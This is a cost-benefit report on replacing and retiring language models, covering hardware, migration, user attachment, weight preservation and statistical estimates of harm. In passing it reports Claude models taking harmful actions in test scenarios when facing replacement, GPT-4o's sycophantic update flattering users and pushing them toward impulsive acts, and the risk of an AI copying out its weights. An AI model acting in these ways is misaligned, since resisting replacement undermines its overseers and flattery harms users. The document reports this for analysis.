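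A developer that wants to retire a model to free hardware should first estimate the cost of keeping it as a slower service, as a separate option. The developer pays for idle capacity, and when hardware is scarce, users of its newer models also face tighter limits or higher prices.

### Upkeep, monitoring and safeguards

An old model needs engineers to keep it working as the software around it changes. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a blog post on the company's policy, separates this upkeep from the cost of having hardware ready, which its writer couldn't estimate even to an order of magnitude. A developer can estimate the upkeep from its own time records, and should count only the hours that retirement would free for other work.

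Monitoring costs depend on how much people use the model. Suppose a service handles 200,000 conversations a day, a filter flags one in 1,000 of them, and each human review costs $5. The reviews cost $365,000 a year, not including the cost of running the filter. If the old model needs a new filter to meet the challenger's standard, the developer adds the filter's cost to the cost of keeping that model, as NPTEL adds the cost of an upgrade to the value of an old machine. A filter that already covers the developer's other models may add little.

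The developer pays these bills, apart from one that rarely reaches its accounts: the time lost by people whose harmless requests the filter blocks.

### Testing a replacement

The customer-service software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chose a successor. The team began with 11 models that had passed the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Two couldn't keep to the required output format, three weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. To judge accuracy, three people marked 146 answers together, and the team used their marks to work out how often its automatic grader was wrong.

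Anthropic's recommended replacement, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the most accurate, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region Verint needed. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. It expected these models to give equal or better answers, faster and at a lower price. The old prompt (the standing instructions to the model) worked surprisingly well on the new models, and rewriting it didn't clearly improve the results.

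For Verint, most of the work lay in finding and testing a successor. The savings from a cheaper model belong in the challenger's running cost, and subtracting them from the testing cost as well would count them twice. The testing cost also recurs with each cycle, which Casey and colleagues put at roughly 12 months, and Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models. A customer can estimate this entry in staff hours by multiplying the hours its last migration took by the number of products affected.

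### Rewriting applications

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved an application off a retired model, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The changes were mostly small. The median number of lines added was 6 for applications that only send prompts, 63 for those that let the model use tools, 155 for those that search documents, and 693 for those that use fine-tuned models, though the last figure is based on 62 cases.

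The number of lines of code a migration takes is a poor measure of its cost, because the application can stay broken for a long time before anyone writes them. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. Only 27% of those late migrations came within a month. In one application that identified dog breeds, the error handling hid the failure, and the application labeled every dog a golden retriever.

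The 82% figure overstates the damage. Reviewers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs, while 45% looked like planned work with no mention of a failure, perhaps because nobody was using the application. The sample also consists of public code, and a bank's software team may be more careful than a hobbyist. A fair estimate of the damage adds the programmers' time to the value of the service lost while the application was down. Customers and their users bear nearly all of this cost.

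### Lost fine-tuned versions

Many customers fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original. An adapter made for one model can't simply be moved to another, so when the original model is retired, customers have to retrain their adapters or discard them, as *Cross-LoRA* (2025) explains. Retraining is often impossible because the original data is no longer available. In tests on Llama 3.1, *ReLoRA* (2026) found that old adapters also performed worse on every updated version of the same model than on the original.

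The cost of replacing a customer's adapter is the cost of reaching the same performance again, including new data, training and testing. The money the customer spent on the first adapter is sunk, so it doesn't count. If nobody can rebuild the adapter at a sensible price, the cost is the value of the lost performance.

*Cross-LoRA* proposes a way to transfer adapters between different models without the original data, which could reduce this cost. The method is little help to customers whose fine-tuned models exist only on the developer's servers.

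### Turning one-time costs into annual ones

Testing, rewriting and retraining happen once for each replacement, so the study treats them like the installation cost of a machine and spreads them over the challenger's life. At 10% interest, a switching cost of $5 million comes to about $2 million a year if the challenger stays in service for three years, but $5.5 million if it lasts only one. Anthropic tells users that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release, so a one-year life is realistic.

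### Losing a model that people prefer

When a model is replaced, some users lose something that programmers cannot fix. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the campaign to save GPT-4o, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu wrote a set of categories and had GPT-4o mini sort the posts into them. Removing posts that were too short or vague to interpret left 57,419.

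About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count under two headings. The most common reasons were trust and a continuing relationship (37% of the posts with reasons), the model's style and the quality of its answers (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%). Almost half of all the posts made a specific demand. Of these, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% called for access to be restored or maintained, and only about 1% asked for compensation or similar redress.

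These figures show what campaigners cared about, but not how many of GPT-4o's users felt the same way. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, averaging nearly ten posts each, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. The sorting has also been only partly checked. Wu compared the reasons assigned to 200 posts with one other person's judgment and found moderate to good agreement, but hasn't yet done the same for the themes and demands.

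An earlier study suggests that part of users' loss depends on how the developer retires the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model. In about 13% of them, users described it as part of their work, and in 27% they expressed attachment to it. Rights came up in 28% of the posts where users complained about losing a choice and in 15% of the others. This is only an association, but if the lack of choice caused some of the anger, longer notice or limited access would reduce the loss.

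To estimate users' loss in dollars, a developer could ask what they would pay to keep the model, or count how many keep a subscription mainly to use it. If 20,000 people would each pay $40 a year, losing the model costs them $800,000 a year. Guidance on recreating the model's manner in a newer one may reduce this loss, although Anthropic, which publishes such guidance, acknowledges that it has limits.

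*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. Strong protest may therefore be evidence of both a large loss to users and a harmful dependence. It seems best to enter the loss at the value users put on it, enter any harm from dependence under harm, and then check whether the decision stays the same without the entry for users' loss.

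### What a retired model is still worth

The largest part of a retired model's salvage value is usually the computing capacity it frees. Developers seldom sell a model's weights the way a firm might sell a retired lathe, partly because a buyer would learn their trade secrets.

A stored model also has research value, since researchers can't compare new models with old ones that no longer run. A developer can estimate this value from what its own researchers would pay for access out of their budgets. Outside researchers benefit too, but the developer has no financial reason to count that benefit.

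The weights may also matter as evidence, because a court or regulator with only the record of a conversation can't test how the model would have answered a slightly different question. That requires a working copy. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but doesn't require them to keep the model in working order. A successor can't substitute for the old model either. On 50 test cases, a replacement recommended by the hosting company Groq reversed 19 of the old model's decisions and approved 12% of cases instead of 46%. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain some of the gap.

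Courts have so far shown more interest in records than in model weights. In 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs. OpenAI tried and failed to get the order reversed in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025), but the duty ended, with some exceptions, on October 9 (Willison, 2025). If a court wanted to examine a retired model, the evidence might hurt the developer as easily as help it. A developer that counts only its own costs might then give that evidence a negative value, even though a better-informed verdict would benefit everyone else.

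Finally, stored weights let the developer bring the model back if the replacement disappoints.

### Entering freed capacity only once

Freed capacity is easy to count twice. Suppose the old model uses capacity worth $4 million a year and costs $1 million in upkeep and safeguards. The challenger uses capacity worth $5 million and also costs $1 million in upkeep. These figures leave out harm and switching costs for now.

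| Method | Keep | Replace | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the old model for its capacity | $5 million | $6 million | Keep, by $1 million |
| Credit replacement with the freed capacity | $1 million | $2 million | Keep, by $1 million |
| Do both | $5 million | $2 million | Replace, by $3 million |

Either of the first two methods works. The third counts the same $4 million twice, as a cost of keeping the model and as a gain from retiring it. Mixing the insider's and outsider's methods for a machine causes the same double counting.

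The same error is harder to spot when the best use for the freed processors is to run the challenger. If the developer values the processors at the profit the challenger would earn on them, and also lists that profit as a benefit of replacing, it counts the profit twice. Using the processors' rental price on both sides avoids this.

A developer can also overestimate the salvage value of a retired model. Ant Group kept 3,000 silent processors partly so that the platform could return to an earlier version. A model kept ready for immediate return still occupies its hardware. Moving the weights to cheap storage frees that hardware but makes a return slower.

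### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost first step. The storage is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2,000 gigabytes, which at two cents per gigabyte per month costs $480 a year. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* welcomed the policy but noted that it doesn't cover what happens if the company closes, and suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case.

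Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. It also asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic then provided both.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat product and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose this model because many users and researchers found it unusually compelling. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter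 for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but don't edit them.

For a replacement study, Opus 3's status is closer to restricted access than to retirement. Anthropic still pays to serve it, so it can't count all of the model's hardware as freed. Paying users keep the model they like, and researchers keep their access. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models, citing the cost of serving them, which grows linearly with the number of models kept available.

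### When salvage value is negative

An old machine has a negative salvage value when removing it costs more than the scrap is worth. Stored weights can also have a negative salvage value, because someone has to guard them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei's reasons for delaying the next model included time to "improve the security guarding its model weights", so even a leading developer may lose weeks to improving security.

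For some models, no affordable security may be enough. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a model that is found, after months in service, to be extremely capable at designing biological weapons. Keeping its weights could be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made its commitment to preserve model weights. Anthropic's announcement mentions no exception for a dangerous model.

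The arithmetic supports the worry in extreme cases. If stored weights have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being stolen and causing $50 billion of harm, their expected cost is $5 million a year, far more than most research uses would be worth. This figure should include only the harm that theft would add, which is close to zero if anyone can already download a more capable model. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested a middle course, which is to keep such a model offline in a high-security facility for researchers and set a fixed date for deleting it.

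Some costs remain even after a model is deleted. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) lists six things a withdrawn system can leave behind in an organization: lost trust, unsettled responsibility, staff who have lost their skills, corrupted data, procedures built around the system, and lasting disadvantage for the people it treated unfairly.

Frimpong's best-documented case is a system that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and reports that year showed compensation had reached fewer than half of the recognized victims. There is much less evidence about Frimpong's other case, a hiring tool that Amazon dropped because it marked down women. No independent account shows whether the tool changed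 how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards. Neither system was a chatbot, so both are only rough guides to the effects that might remain after a language model is retired.

Compensation for past mistakes is due whether the system is kept or retired, so the comparison excludes it, along with any sunk costs. Further damage, such as more false entries in official records each year the system runs, counts against keeping it. The need to retrain staff to work without the system counts against retiring it.

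### Possible costs to the model itself

Anthropic lists four downsides of retiring models, including the losses to users and researchers. It also lists a safety risk, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Haggstrom objects to keeping weights to reduce this risk, arguing that a developer that has to avoid provoking its model shouldn't have deployed it.

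The last downside, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models, and that interviews are an imperfect way to learn their preferences, since the answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. Critics quoted in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suspect that outside interviewers would have got less neutral answers from Sonnet 3.6. According to the post, neither Anthropic's interviews nor outside ones are likely to reveal the model's real preferences.

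The programmer Simon Willison, also quoted there, dismisses the welfare argument as "bizarre science fiction", though he supports archiving weights for other reasons. Haggstrom thinks the possibility deserves some precaution.

Nobody has a defensible dollar figure for this entry, and even its sign is uncertain. If retirement could harm a model, so could some of its work in service, as Anthropic also mentions. A study can list the entry without a figure and report how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the capacity example, keeping the model is $1 million a year cheaper. A welfare cost of retirement would strengthen the case for keeping it, while a welfare cost of continued service would have to exceed $1 million a year to reverse the result. Preserving the weights is an inexpensive precaution in either case, unless the model is dangerous to store.

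### Whose costs count

The table adds harm and switching costs to the same example. The developer's columns include only the costs it expects to bear, such as damages, customer support and lost subscriptions. The other two columns include costs to everyone. All figures are in millions of dollars a year, with switching costs already annualized.

| Entry | Developer: keep | Developer: replace | Everyone: keep | Everyone: replace |
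|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Upkeep and safeguards | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Testing, rewriting and retraining | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Users' loss of the old model | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

The developer should keep the model if it counts only its own costs, but replace it if it counts everyone's. The answers differ because the developer expects to pay for only a twelfth of the harm.

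The columns for everyone include the harm but not the damages the developer pays. Damages move money from the developer to the victims, and the $6 million already includes the victims' losses. Lawyers' fees would be an extra cost, because they use up people's time.

Considering only its own costs and benefits can also lead a developer to replace a model too early when the old and new models are equally safe, because it ignores most of the switching costs. In Kim's data, only 8% of the applications whose new model is known moved to another provider. Kim concludes that a provider would lose few customers by giving longer notice. But the same figure suggests that it also loses few by giving short notice, so it has little commercial reason to give more.

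Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. Kim's estimates imply that extending notice from 60 days to 180 would cut the share of late migrations from 89% to just under two-thirds, although they compare different models and providers and don't come from an experiment. But in the example, the extra 120 days would add about $1.5 million of expected harm.

Wu observes that large organizations can protect themselves through contracts and technical resources, while individuals and small firms usually can't. The people a bad decision would hurt most may therefore have the least influence over it. A developer can at least publish both totals, so that others can see when it based the decision on its own interests.

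The wider total depends heavily on the old model's expected harm, which is the least certain entry. If that harm were below $5 million a year instead of $6 million, with everything else unchanged, keeping the model would be cheaper for everyone combined as well.

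## Estimating harm when the safety record is uncertain

Expected harm is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = exposure × harm rate × cost per event

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of conversations next year. The harm rate is the expected number of serious events per unit of exposure, and the cost per event is the average total loss to everyone when one happens. If a model will handle 200 million conversations next year at a rate of 2.75 events per 100 million, the expected number of events is 2 × 2.75 = 5.5. At an average cost of $1 million per event, the expected harm is $5.5 million.

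A developer can forecast exposure from its own traffic. The rate of serious events is much harder to estimate, because they are rare and a new model has had little time to cause any. The formula also treats this rate as constant, although it can drift as users and attackers change. The developer should write down what counts as a serious event before looking at any records, and apply the same definition to both models.

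### Two invented safety records

Suppose the defender has had 5 serious events in 200 million conversations, and the challenger has had none in 10 million. Dividing events by conversations gives a rate of 2.5 per 100 million for the defender and zero for the challenger. The zero shouldn't be trusted, because a model as dangerous as the defender would average only 0.25 serious events in 10 million conversations and would have a 78% chance of having none.

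| | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events | 5 | 0 |
| Conversations | 200 million | 10 million |
| Mean rate per 100 million | 2.75 | 5 |
| Median rate per 100 million | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 95% upper bound per 100 million | 5.3 | 30 |

The mean rates come from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a range of plausible rates (the prior) and adjusts it in the light of the record. A common default, the Jeffreys prior, gives each rate r a weight proportional to 1/√r. If events happen independently, the chance of seeing k of them in exposure E is proportional to r^k × e^(−rE). Multiplying the two produces a curve known as a gamma distribution, whose mean is

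mean rate = (k + ½) ÷ E

The prior effectively adds half an event to each record. The defender's mean is 5.5 ÷ 200 million, or 2.75 per 100 million, and the challenger's is 0.5 ÷ 10 million, or 5 per 100 million.

The upper bounds don't use the prior. They answer a different question: how high could the true rate be before a record this good would have had only a 5% chance of happening? For the challenger, the chance of no events is e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number. That equals 5% when μ is 3.0, and 3.0 events in 10 million conversations is 30 per 100 million. For the defender, the chance of five events or fewer falls to 5% when the expected number is 10.5, and 10.5 in 200 million is 5.3 per 100 million. (With the half-event prior, the corresponding 95% limits would be 4.9 and 19. The gap is narrower but still large.)

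To match the defender's bound of 5.26 events per 100 million conversations, the challenger needs about 57 million conversations without an event (3.0 ÷ 5.26 × 100 million). It already has 10 million, so it needs 47 million more. If one event occurred during that time, the total needed would rise to about 90 million. Even if the challenger's true rate were the defender's 2.75 per 100 million, it would have only about a one in four chance of completing the next 47 million conversations without an event.

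The challenger's mean rate is nearly twice the defender's, yet the odds that it is the safer model are about even. If x is the challenger's unknown rate multiplied by its exposure, and y is the same product for the defender, then the challenger is safer when x/10 is less than y/200, or equivalently when x is less than 1/21 of x + y. With these two gamma distributions, x's share of the total follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 5.5, and has a 53% probability of falling below 1/21.

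The difference comes from the long upper tail of the challenger's distribution. Its median rate is 2.3, but there is about a 16% chance that its rate exceeds 10, which is practically impossible for the defender. These high rates raise the challenger's mean but have little effect on the odds that it has the lower rate. Similarly, in a forecast for next year's 200 million conversations, the challenger is more likely to cause no events (22%, compared with 2% for the defender), but its expected number of events is higher (10, compared with 5.5).

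A replacement study should use the mean, because expected harm is proportional to the rate, and the harm would be that much greater if the rate turned out to be high. At $1 million per event, the challenger's expected harm is $10 million a year against the defender's $5.5 million. But the challenger's figure comes entirely from the prior. If the developer added a whole event instead of half, the challenger's mean would double from 5 to 10 per 100 million, while the defender's would rise only from 2.75 to 3. A study that reports the challenger's rate as "5 per 100 million" should therefore say that the figure is an assumption and not a measurement.

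### Borrowing the old model's record

A developer will want to use more evidence than the challenger's ten million conversations, since it built the challenger to be an improvement and knows a good deal about the defender. One tempting shortcut is to use the defender's range of plausible rates as the prior for the challenger. This amounts to adding the two records together, which gives 5.5 ÷ 210 million, or 2.6 per 100 million, and makes the challenger look slightly safer than the defender. The shortcut seems cautious because the developer expected an improvement but assumed only that the two models were equal.

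Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that using an old system's estimated reliability as the prior for its replacement isn't cautious. They study safety software, such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems, and measure reliability as the probability that a system fails when it has to act. Regulators in several industries rely on claims that a new product is no worse than an old one. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

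In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, instead of choosing a complete prior. The method then searches all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate.

In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old version fails with probability p and has confidence c that the new version is no worse. With probability c, the new version fails at most as often as the old one. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and since the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, it might fail every time. The highest possible expected failure probability is therefore

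c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

For p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this comes to 0.0009 + 0.1 = 0.1009, where the 0.1 comes from the assessor's 10% doubt. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new product is at least as good as the old one still can't rule out an expected failure probability about a hundred times higher.

Testing quickly removes the most extreme possibilities, since software that always fails would fail its first test. In the next examples, the assessor also has a 1% doubt that the old version's failure probability is as low as 0.001. Without tests, the bound rises slightly to 1 − (c − 0.01)(1 − p).

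| Failure-free tests of the new version | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11089 | 0.02098 | 0.01099 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

Ten tests without a failure cut the first bound by a factor of more than 20. The worst remaining possibility is then a new version that fails about one time in ten, which has a fair chance of passing ten tests by luck. But no amount of testing brings the bound below 0.001, because the assessor has claimed only that the old version's failure rate is probably no higher than 0.001 and that the new version's is probably no higher than the old one's. Under these claims, both rates could be exactly 0.001.

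The assessor needs to specify more about the old version to get below that floor. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who has a full distribution for the old version's failure probability, with a mean of about 0.001, and is certain that the new version is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000026. The shortcut, which uses the old version's distribution as the new version's prior, gives about 0.000009, roughly a third of the worst-case figure.

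The shortcut goes wrong because it assumes that whenever the old version is bad, the new version is equally bad. Under that assumption, a long clean run almost rules out those cases. But "no worse" also allows the new version to be somewhat better than a bad old one, just good enough to pass the tests but still worse than the assessor hopes. A clean run does much less to rule out that possibility.

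Nobody appears to have published this calculation for a language model, but the formula also applies to the invented case. The inputs are the defender's full distribution of rates, 90% confidence that the challenger is no worse, and the challenger's 10 million clean conversations. With these inputs, the challenger's worst-case expected rate is about 3.2 per 100 million, higher than the defender's 2.75. The shortcut gave 2.6, which ranked the challenger as safer. The developer would have to be about 98% sure that the challenger is no worse to bring the worst case down to 2.75.

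It's unclear how to arrive at a figure like 98%. Littlewood and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily and knew of no case of anyone quantifying c. They suggest estimating it from the history of similar changes, such as how often a bug fix has made a product worse.

### What supports a claim of improvement

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the method from expected failure probabilities to confidence that the failure probability is below a chosen limit. It also examines more closely the reasons for believing that a new version is better.

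Some reasons to think a new system is no worse than the old one are much stronger than others. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, the new system should fail only in cases where the old one would have failed too, so it is very probably no worse, whatever the old failure rate was. If they instead build a new system by a better process, they know only that such systems are usually better. This one could still be worse if it turned out unusually badly for its process or the old one turned out unusually well.

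Among the listed options, adding an output filter to the defender is close to the first case, although users may rephrase their requests to get around it. Replacing the defender with a newly trained challenger is the second case. A developer can therefore justify a higher c for keeping the defender with a new filter than for replacing it, even if the developer expects the challenger to be safer on average.

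The 2021 paper finds that, surprisingly, a longer safety record in one setting can sometimes weaken a safety claim about another. In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another where conditions are probably no harder. It is 90% sure that the car meets a goal of one fatal event in 10 billion miles, and it wants 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than one in 100 million, roughly the average for American drivers. Without using evidence from the first city, it would need to drive about 75.5 million clean miles, meaning miles without a fatal event, in the second. Clean miles from the first city can reduce that requirement, sometimes to zero, but in the paper's examples this benefit peaks at around 500 million miles and then declines.

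The reason is that the company has stated how likely the second city is to be no harder than the first, but not how bad the car could be there if it is harder. As the first record grows, the car looks almost perfect in the first city, but it could still be just inadequate in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to that belief, and they agree that experience wouldn't usually support it. The remedy is to find evidence against it and add that evidence to the calculation. A developer whose defender has a spotless record faces the same problem, because that record doesn't show that the next model will be good.

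These 2021 formulas assume no failures in either record, so they can't be used with the defender's five events. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, allow for past failures, but only for a single piece of software. They calculate the worst-case chance that it will get through a given number of future demands without failing. They also warn that an assumption can be cautious for one question but not for another. In the invented case, the challenger is more likely to have an event-free year but has a higher expected number of events, so the developer should decide which question it is asking before doing the arithmetic.

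### When a clean record stops being reassuring

Conversations are often linked, although everything so far treats them as independent. One person may talk to a model every day for months, a business may send it thousands of nearly identical requests, and a trick for getting past its safeguards can spread online in an afternoon. A model might therefore go 10 million conversations without an event and then have 50 in a week, all with the same cause.

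Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine how doubt about the independence of tests affects an assessor's confidence. Their model adds one number, the chance that a failure follows another failure. If the assessor thinks there is even a small chance that test results tend to repeat one another, confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, but then falls towards zero.

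Success can undermine confidence when the tests may not be independent. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so software that fails with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or a billion. If the tests were independent, the same software would almost certainly fail at least once in a billion tests. After a long enough run without failures, it is more plausible that the tests were repeating one another than that the software was both imperfect and very lucky.

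This could happen if all the tests were too easy, or if the people checking the results were missing failures. The effect can be large. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which software passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt that they are independent, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

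There are two ways around this problem. The first is for the software to be simple enough to have no faults, because that would also explain an endless run without failures. Salako and Zhao think this is possible for some reactor protection software, but not for self-driving cars, which depend on imperfect machine learning. Language models surely can't be fault-free either. The second is for the record to contain a few failures among many successes. This shows that the results weren't all repeating one another, so confidence can grow again, although each extra failure greatly increases the amount of testing required.

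The defender's five events show that someone notices when it causes harm, but the challenger's zero could mean either that it is safe or that reports of harm aren't reaching the developer. The developer can check by inserting known harmful transcripts into its monitoring system and counting how many the monitors catch.

### A replacement that proved worse

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one it thought was better, then withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the mistake.

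The new version reached all users on Friday, April 25. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good before release. So did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of everyone else. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the formal release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favorable test results over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

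More of the same testing would probably not have helped. OpenAI thinks the update was more sycophantic partly because its training gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like agreeable answers. The A/B tests also measured what users liked, so they had the same blind spot. More positive results from them would only have made OpenAI more confident. In Salako and Zhao's terms, failures were going undetected, and the test results were repeating one another.

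The episode also shows how a developer might estimate c. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. If four of the five had been no worse than the version before, adding half an event to each count would give c = 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Five updates is a tiny sample, but 0.75 is far below the 0.98 that the hypothetical challenger needs.

OpenAI limited the harm by reversing the decision quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people. The extra harm from a bad replacement is the difference in rates multiplied by the amount of use before someone reverses it. Suppose the hypothetical challenger's true rate is 30 per 100 million, the top of its range. It would be expected to cause about 54 more events than the defender over a full year, but only about 0.75 more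 if the developer restored the defender after five days.

That saving depends on the developer noticing the problem in time. Users could see within hours that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and many posted examples. A harm that builds up over months of conversation would not be noticeable by the end of the weekend.

### Why AI records are harder to read

Failures of a reactor protection system get recorded, but much of the harm from a chatbot happens out of the developer's sight. If the developer learns of only a fraction q of serious events, it should divide its estimated rate by q. If it plants 100 known harmful transcripts and its monitors catch 40, for example, its estimate of q is 0.4. The defender's mean rate is then 5.5 ÷ (0.4 × 200 million), or about 6.9 per 100 million instead of 2.75.

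If q is the same for both models, this correction doesn't change which of them looks safer. It does change how harm compares with everything else in the study, since expected harm rises from $5.5 million to almost $14 million while the computing bill stays the same. But q is usually lower for the newer model, because reports take time, and this makes the model look safer than it is. Adam Raine's parents, for example, sued OpenAI four months after his death, which followed months of conversation. If only a quarter of the harm done in the challenger's first 10 million conversations would have come to light by now, its record is equivalent to only 2.5 million conversations, and the upper bound on its rate of harm rises from 30 to 120 per 100 million.

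Even when an event is known, people may disagree about whether the model caused it. Courts have yet to decide the allegations in the lawsuits over GPT-4o, for example. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have come to harm without the model, so the study should count only the harm that the model added. Suppose reviewers agree that the defender caused two of its five events and think it is as likely as not to have caused each of the others. Counting each disputed event as half gives 3.5 events and a mean rate of 2.0 per 100 million. The rate is 1.25 if all the disputed events are left out and 2.75 if they are all included. That whole range is worth carrying through the study. Reviewers should also judge each case without knowing which model was involved, since a developer keen to launch the challenger might otherwise judge the defender's record more strictly.

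Differences between users can distort a comparison even more. A model's overall rate is an average across types of use:

overall rate = sum over all types of (share of conversations × rate for that type)

Suppose 10% of the defender's conversations are personal ones about health or relationships, and all five events came from those 20 million conversations. The challenger has so far served mostly programmers, and only 2% of its conversations are personal. It has had no events in those 200,000 conversations, but the sample is so small that the upper bound on its rate for personal conversations is 1,500 per 100 million, compared with about 53 for the defender. Once the challenger replaces the defender, it will serve the defender's users, so the developer should estimate a rate for each type of use and weight the rates by the defender's mix of uses.

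Littlewood and colleagues point to a famous example of this mistake from rocketry. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, part of its guidance system, in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding than the old one.

For rare disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, the record is almost useless. If the defender has caused no disasters in a year of 200 million conversations, the 95% upper bound is 1.5 disasters per 100 million conversations, or three a year at that level of use. If each disaster costs $10 billion, the expected harm could be anywhere from nothing to $30 billion a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 billion conversations, a service with a million conversations a day would need about 82 years without a disaster.

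The number of conversations is a poor measure of exposure to deliberate misuse, because the risk depends on a few people with dangerous intentions and on whether the model gives them real help. Ten million recipe requests provide no evidence of either. A developer has to rely on tests of what the model can do, attempts by experts to break its safeguards, and estimates of how many people would misuse it. Those estimates are guesses, and a study should list them on a separate line from the harms it can count.

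### Putting a price on harm or setting a limit

The formula requires a cost for each event, including deaths. Economists usually estimate the cost of a death from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Many people think this is the wrong way to treat serious harm, and would instead set a limit on it that no saving could justify exceeding.

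The best argument for putting a price on an event is that the developer will set one anyway, even unintentionally. Suppose the challenger would save $3 million a year in running costs but, at the mean rates, cause 4.5 more events a year. A developer that switches is treating each event as costing less than about $667,000, and one that keeps the defender is treating it as costing more. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it.

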